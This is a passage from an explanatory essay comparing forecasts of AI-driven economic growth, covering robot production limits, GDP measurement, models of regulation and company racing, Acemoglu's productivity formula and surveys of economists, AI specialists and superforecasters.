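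Under the simple formula, an economy with $3 of capital for each $1 of output would grow by only 28% a year, even if it invested everything it produced. To double output in a year, its capital would have to be about three times as productive. This is possible in principle, because today's capital includes homes, shops and offices that robots wouldn't need, and many factories stand idle at night. But an economy that built only factories would have nothing to sell to consumers, and any output that people consumed would slow the doubling.

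Robots are still far from reproducing this quickly. According to *The industrial explosion*, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that yearly production doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

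Annual output of humanoid robots, now roughly 17,000, would have to double about 16 times to reach a billion. Even if it doubled every year from now on, that would take until the early 2040s, just beyond the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas discuss. Other kinds of robot could do much of the work, and converting existing factories could raise output substantially at the start. But the first few doublings could take much longer than a year.

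In a podcast interview (Moorhouse 2026), Binder argues that the result holds even with heavy regulation and that competition would make it hard for countries to choose slow growth. A reader who recommended the interview thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said little about how likely it was. The objection is fair because input-output tables describe what factories can produce, not what investors will fund or governments will permit.

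An economy that doubled every year would grow far faster than any economy has so far, but its growth would become explosive only if the machines kept improving. Many models leave out construction time, which has a large effect on when such rapid growth could begin. Robot production and factory building times are easy to measure and should change before GDP does.

### What GDP fails to measure

Economists who look only at GDP could miss some of these changes. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for better chips and algorithms, the paper finds that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. The price of a given amount of AI output therefore fell by almost 90% a year. If AI made up 1% of what people bought and statisticians accepted this adjustment in full, AI would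 add several percentage points to GDP growth.

But most AI output is not a final purchase. When a firm uses AI to write its software, GDP rises only if the firm's own products become better or more plentiful. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit people get from using AI at home, for instance to plan a trip or understand a medical bill.

Even the construction boom has had little effect on American GDP so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The United States imports most of the equipment, and imports do not count towards its GDP. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%. These figures cover only the effects on demand and leave out any productivity gains from AI, which Furman thinks are small so far.

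In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that theory alone cannot predict how full automation would change measured growth if it also brought new goods. To measure GDP growth, statisticians compare this year's quantity of each good with last year's and weight each good by how much people spend on it. A new good has no quantity from the year before, so the benefit of its invention does not appear in measured growth. If people keep moving their spending to the newest goods, GDP can grow steadily even while the output of each good explodes.

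GDP can also rise long before most people are better off, because it counts a robot that builds other robots as soon as a firm buys it. MacAskill could therefore win the bet during a construction boom that had not yet raised anyone's consumption. Moll could win even if AI had transformed daily life, because official statistics might barely record the change.

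## Governments, companies and the public reacting to fast progress

An economy could have the savings, machines and electricity for explosive growth and still grow slowly because voters or governments object. Most takeoff models leave this possibility out. The simple epidemic model similarly leaves out people's reactions by keeping their contacts fixed while the disease spreads.

Takeoff models include some reactions to AI progress, mainly ones that speed it up. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, investors "wake up" and invest heavily in larger training runs, but the simulation doesn't include regulators or a worried public slowing them down.

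Modellers sometimes deliberately leave out the response to fast progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* assumes no British policy intervention, so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. Such a scenario is a useful warning of what could happen if nobody acted, but it is not a forecast.

### A toy example of braking and racing

A modeller can add a reaction to the basic software loop by letting research compute change as software improves instead of holding it fixed. The toy example below does this with invented reactions, using λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes a year.

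| Reaction each time software efficiency doubles | Time for ten doublings | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years | Efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 years |
| Companies race and raise research compute by 20% | 5.1 years | Efficiency becomes infinite after about 6 years |
| Governments cut research compute by 20% | 13.6 years | Each doubling takes 7% longer than the last |
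| Governments cut research compute by a tenth of its original amount | 12.1 years | Research stops, with software about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start |

A cut of 11% per doubling is enough to cancel the acceleration. If governments instead halved research compute just once, the singularity would only move from year 15 to year 23.

In the last row, the first five doublings take about a year each, so an observer in year 5 would see steady exponential growth and no sign of the coming plateau.

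These reactions happen immediately, while real governments take time to act. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software becomes several hundred times more efficient within 17 months. A law that took that long to pass would arrive late. They warn that capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, and they urge governments to learn more about how far AI companies have automated their research.

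### How Erdil and Besiroglu weighed the objections

The most systematic treatment of regulation is still the 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent it:

- **Unlikely (10–33%):** regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI that does not reliably do what people want; official statistics that fail to record the growth.
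- **Very unlikely (1–10%):** research that proves harder than expected; a preference for human-made goods; the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth; physical limits.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI can do most or all human tasks. If the nine objections to explosive growth were independent, the chance that none of them held would be between 9% and 57%. But they argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the combined case against explosive growth weaker than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest. For example, if AI is less valuable than the models imply, governments will also give up less by restricting it.

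These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls the review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could slow AI for a time, because large training runs need huge data centres, which are easy to find. But better software keeps reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every nine months, a rule that catches a dangerous training run today would have to cover runs about 100 times smaller in five years. Enforcement would require more and more surveillance. Governments would also be tempted to relax the rules for the wealth and military power they could gain from advanced AI. They therefore expect regulation to work something like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

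Its historical example is Britain, which tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to keep its industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving the country. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that six government departments took part, but that the rules did not cover the tools used to build the machines. Smugglers and emigrants spread the technology anyway. This is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about rules on domestic use, since Britain never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines.

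Nuclear power is a stronger reason to doubt explosive growth, because many countries restricted it despite its benefits. Besiroglu replies that energy accounts for only about 5% of what the world economy spends on inputs, while labour accounts for 65–70%, so restricting AI would cost far more. That is true, but people may also see AI as more dangerous than nuclear power, and fear could lead them to support restrictions despite the cost. Besiroglu thinks regulation could delay explosive growth by several years and would work best early, before it is clear how much money AI can make.

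### Rules that keep people in the loop

Governments can also leave AI research alone and restrict what AI may do. They could require a human judge to decide each case or a doctor to approve each treatment. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* lists licensing rules that bar AI systems from certain tasks without a certificate. Liability has a similar effect without a ban, since a hospital that must pay for an AI system's mistakes may keep a doctor in charge.

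In the task model, it makes no difference whether people do a task because machines can't or because the law requires it. Suppose such rules permanently reserve 25% of tasks for people and σ is one third. If people from the automated tasks can move into the reserved ones, unlimited AI raises output eightfold. That is growth of 30% a year if spread evenly over eight years, or 11% a year over twenty. If the rules reserve only 5% of tasks, output can rise 89-fold. Professional rules therefore cap output, and they also slow growth if governments lift them gradually.

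In simulations by RAND, an American policy research organisation, an economy that embraces AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045 than one that limits AI to being a tool for people.

Unlike most other brakes on AI, liability does not need international agreement. Erdil and Besiroglu note that users will hold back out of self-interest if unreliable AI costs them more than it earns them. However, a liability rule for hospitals does little to slow an AI company's internal research.

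### Why companies might speed up

Caution protects an AI company much less than it protects a person from illness in an epidemic, because the company's rivals can still cause a disaster and may take its customers as well.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A faster company has a better chance of leading the market, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, and it bears only part of that added risk.

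| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Takeoff here is the period from AI that automates the engineering in AI research to AI that outperforms top human experts. The figures in the row for three racing companies are assumptions. Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model's results are the differences between this row and the others, and those differences depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe in a three-way race is 25% rather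 than 75%, a shared rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

In the model, one company's restraint achieves little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

Even the common rule only delays takeoff. It cuts the share of compute spent on research more than 800-fold, but takeoff takes less than four times as long because the companies' total compute keeps doubling every six months. A company that pauses therefore has more chips when it resumes, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also assumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a company starting a year late could keep to the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A government that wanted a longer delay would also have to slow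 data centre construction.

Competition between countries limits how long any such rule could last. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays takeoff by no more than a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

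### Signs of restraint in late 2026

AI companies and their staff now openly discuss slowing down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some of its more than two dozen sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

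Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can still use its best model to build the next one and can shift chips from serving customers to research. Lost sales would eventually make it harder to buy more chips, but in the short run the gap between AI research and the wider economy would grow. The clearest example of slower research in Mills's report is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining a recent model to improve security.

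Public opinion also favours slowing down. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people cannot slow AI research by changing their own habits, the way they can slow an epidemic by staying at home. They have to act through elections, laws or boycotts.

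California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, according to the trade publication The Paypers, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about as much as OpenAI's 2026 compute budget allows for ten minutes of spending. These laws make it easier to see what companies are doing, but disclosure and audits do not by themselves limit the pace of research.

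### Signs of racing

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

Gan's model suggests that safety measures alone could encourage racing. If every company raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, each month of progress would become less dangerous, so the companies would raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

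OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, which also suggests a race. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Some executives support limits that would bind every company. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for such limits, and Amodei has written in favour of pacing development. This fits Gan's model, in which a company may want a common rule but loses by slowing down alone. The companies may also need a government to impose the rule, because competition law could stop them from agreeing on one themselves.

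So far, the reactions that speed up research have shown up in budgets and measured progress, while those that slow it have mostly been statements, delayed releases and disclosure rules. Models that leave out the slowing reactions may therefore be more realistic for the near future than their critics suggest. That could change quickly after a serious accident, which Erdil and Besiroglu also thought might scare people into action.

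### Whether one developer is enough

Erdil and Besiroglu think that blocking explosive growth would generally require lasting global cooperation. A software intelligence explosion would be even harder to block, because a single company could produce one with chips it already owns. If nine out of ten developers stopped, the tenth could continue, and a country that welcomed that developer might gain a military advantage.

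Such a developer would still depend on a power company to supply its data centre, courts to enforce its contracts and suppliers to replace broken equipment. Besiroglu notes that only one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and that one manufacturer produces most of the chips. A government could cut off electricity within hours, but export controls on new chips would do little against an explosion that runs on existing ones.

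This dependence lets the host government stop a takeoff, but a government that feared a foreign rival might protect the company instead. Explosive growth in the wider economy is harder to achieve from one country, since it needs factories, customers and building permits in many places. AI research could therefore take off in one permissive country while regulation elsewhere kept world economic growth much lower.

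A modeller can add a simple slowdown by changing one term in the software equation, but modelling a race requires several developers who respond to one another. The hardest part is choosing how strongly each side reacts. Opinion polls cannot settle this, because they do not show how much research a government would stop. Developers could instead report each quarter what share of their compute goes to capability research. If that share fell as their systems became more capable, modellers could put the measured slowdown in the equation, but if it rose, they would have to model a race.

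## What slow-growth forecasts leave out, and who counts as an outsider

Forecasts of slow growth also come from short formulas that leave mechanisms out. The best-known forecast is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

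### Acemoglu's calculation

When an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly the saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu applied it to AI by multiplying four numbers:

productivity gain = (share of tasks AI could affect) × (share of those where using AI pays) × (saving in labour costs) × (labour's share of the value of that work)

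The first two give the share of all work that AI changes within ten years, 4.6%. The last two give an average cost saving of about 15% on that work. Acemoglu then lowered the result to about 0.5%, because early studies of AI looked at tasks that are easy to learn. Later gains would have to come from tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warns readers not to mistake 0.71% over a decade for 0.71 points a year. Its author would find the yearly figure plausible, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, got almost exactly that using Acemoglu's formula.

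| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of that work | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

About half of the tenfold difference comes from the first row. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel instead used a study of the abilities a job requires, and neither definition is obviously right.

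Their second change is easier to defend. The 23% comes from a study of what share of computer vision tasks American firms could profitably automate at current costs. Using that number for the next ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The share rises to about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. To estimate the cost saving, Aghion and Bunel added a study in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 56%. Acemoglu had excluded it because it covered one narrowly defined task.

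Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest published values for each input. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lets readers enter their own values. It also puts the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic, which uses a similar formula, at 2.1 points a year until 2030.

### What the formula cannot show

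The formula describes AI at about its 2023 level, and anyone who expects better AI can raise the inputs. But it has no term for research, so faster research cannot raise its result. Even if AI did every task at no cost, the gain would be 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for small changes. Cutting all costs by 57% would let the same spending buy 2.3 times as much, a gain of over 130%, not the 57% the formula gives. Because the formula cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs, a low result from it is no evidence against explosive growth.

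*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismisses faster research in a single sentence while claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy. It argues that even a mild change, such as more research fields making advances with large amounts of computation, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel say they leave out the automation of research. They expect the gains they do count to last only until the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas better research would raise growth permanently.

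The formula also omits some factors that could slow growth. Aghion and Bunel mention that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new competitors. They think similar barriers to competition reduced the gains from earlier digital technology.

Over ten years, leaving out the research term may matter less than critics suggest, because productivity rises only after research produces ideas and firms use them. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The omission matters much more if readers use Acemoglu's number to judge what AI could do by 2050.

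### Fourteen forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025 of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do all work within 20 years, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model.

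Several of the twelve low forecasts share inputs or methods, so they are not independent. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe takes its three main inputs from Acemoglu's paper, and a European Central Bank estimate uses the same formula. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which forecasts 0.15 points, also relies on the 23% from the computer vision study. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity gain from two other forecasts on the list. Several forecasts also exclude whole categories of change. Goldman Sachs left out outdoor and physical work, and Penn Wharton left out new and better products.

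The high forecasts also need careful reading. With some reasonable inputs, GATE produces average American growth of 30% a year over the next ten years, but Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he did not expect this. The 18 points describe what would follow if full automation arrived on schedule, and the scenario does not estimate how likely that is.

An extra 30% a year for ten years makes an economy about 14 times as large. If either Acemoglu's forecast or GATE's is right, the other is wrong by roughly that factor, so a government is not automatically safer planning around the lower one.

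### Why debate has not brought the two sides together

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle the disagreement through argument. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 specialists in AI and other risks. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance, and the median AI specialist gave it 25%.

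The institute rewarded participants for explaining their reasons and for predicting the other group's answers, which should have encouraged each side to learn the other's best arguments. By the end, the AI specialists' forecast was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had moved further away, to 2.5%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months. They had to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

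The sceptic who debated Besiroglu in the magazine in 2023 concludes in the article that the arguments are weak and that people hold strong starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI. The model by Jones and Tonetti illustrates the problem because it gives infinite income under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others.

Two people can update correctly on the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose one starts with a 5% probability of explosive growth and the other with 25%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. They should move to about 10% and 40%. To bring the first person to 50%, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely.

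Few arguments in this debate are that strong. In a talk summarised in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu notes that a $50,000 chip performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If software used the chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, the chip could earn back its cost within a year, and the economy could double every year. This will convince people who already expect such software soon, but it gives doubters no reason to expect it.

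### Asking economists and AI specialists the same question

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put identical questions about the American economy to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They also asked what would happen in a "rapid" scenario. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no more than human cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. These are the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth over the five years leading up to each date:

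| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The two professions disagree much less in the survey than in public debate. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read essay on AI, as saying that growth could reach 30% a year or more. They also quote an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect repeated doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. The median AI specialist in the survey expected much slower growth, even if AI progressed rapidly. People who publish forecasts may hold stronger views than their colleagues. The survey may also have missed many people who expect explosive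 growth, because only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and only 27 of those in the final sample worked in the AI industry.

The survey also tested Cunningham's claim that the two sides disagree about AI, not economics. Among economists, different views of how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16% of the total variation in forecasts for 2030, while different views of how fast AI would improve accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This result counts against Cunningham, but economists reading the same scenario may have imagined different AI abilities, and some AI insiders expect AI well beyond what the scenario describes. A later panel by the same institute gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same growth forecasts.

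The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists based their answers on slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several added that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. They also agreed that faster research was the most promising way for AI to raise GDP, the channel Acemoglu's formula omits.

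The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile even with a cautious model. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. In the Jones and Tonetti formula, unlimited cognitive labour alone adds 19% to 48%, depending on what displaced workers do. The rapid scenario also includes capable robots and allows twenty years for firms to adopt them. The economists may therefore expect very long delays or large losses elsewhere, for instance from unrest. Karger and colleagues raise another possibility, that forecasters stayed too close to the historical growth figures shown next to each survey question.

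### Who has been right so far

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. On AI, however, both groups had been too cautious. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did much better than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress most. These superforecasters also gave fast economic growth a 2.5% chance.

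Later forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Median forecasts were too low by 13 percentage points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on a cybersecurity test.

Sceptics have a better record on the economy. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve staff concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. People who forecast weak AI would have expected this, as would people who forecast powerful AI and slow adoption.

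### Whether the modellers are outsiders

The comparison with econophysics treats the people who predict explosive growth as outsiders to the relevant field, and some of them are. Tom Davidson studied physics and philosophy, David Roodman mathematics, and Toby Ord computer science and philosophy. But growth economists supplied most of their equations. The 2006 complaint that econophysicists did not know the economics literature applies to the first *AI 2027* model, which left out diminishing returns to research, but not to most of the other models.

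The two sides don't divide by profession either. Philippe Aghion co-wrote both the 2019 model in which automated research can make growth explode and the 2024 estimate of 0.68 points a year. Korinek has co-written forecasts of 2.8 and 18 extra points, and is now an economist at Anthropic, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Jones, who wrote the research equation and argues that weak links limit growth, co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios. In these cases, the forecast depends on what the economists include in the model rather than on their training. In the *AI 2027* dispute, the physicist, titotal, criticized the forecast.

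### Whether outsiders err in one direction

Von Foerster's population curve, which had no ceiling, predicted too much growth, but other outsiders predicted too little. In 1920, the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted an S-shaped curve with a fixed ceiling to American census figures and concluded that the population would level off at about 197 million. It passed 200 million in 1967 and is now more than 340 million.

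AI forecasts show the same mixture. Adding the missing mechanisms made the *AI Futures Project*'s date about five years later, but new data made the date in Davidson's simulation earlier. Acemoglu, a specialist, left out a mechanism that would have raised his result. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing mechanism speeds up or slows growth, so a critic has to name the mechanism and estimate its size. The modeller's profession is a poor substitute for that estimate, but it may suggest where to look, since economists are more likely to notice a missing delay in adoption and AI researchers a missing improvement in the technology.

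### Expertise without a precedent

Growth economists know a lot about how societies absorbed electricity and computers. That knowledge applies directly to firms, prices, investment and official statistics, which will still exist when AI is much better. It applies less well to the claim that machines could replace labour throughout the economy, because no earlier technology did that. The lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth is a good reason to start with a low probability of it. But an observer in 1750 could have rejected sustained growth of 2% a year per person on the same grounds.

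Economists are also outsiders when they predict what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's forecast shows the risk of misjudging this, because its inputs hold the technology at roughly its 2023 level and cost for a decade. AI researchers are outsiders on what happens after their systems leave the laboratory, when hospitals, courts and customers affect the outcome. A growth forecast needs both kinds of knowledge, and an error in either can make the forecast badly wrong.

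Moll and Imas, economists who accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has begun, come closest to combining them. Their baseline of 4–5% growth is well below what AI insiders predict but above the 3.5% that the median economist in the survey expected with rapid AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the survey will eventually show whose predictions to trust. GDP growth up to 2030 will give little evidence about whether economists or AI specialists forecast better, because both groups predict 2.5%. Their forecasts for rapid progress differ more, but nobody can score those unless such progress occurs.
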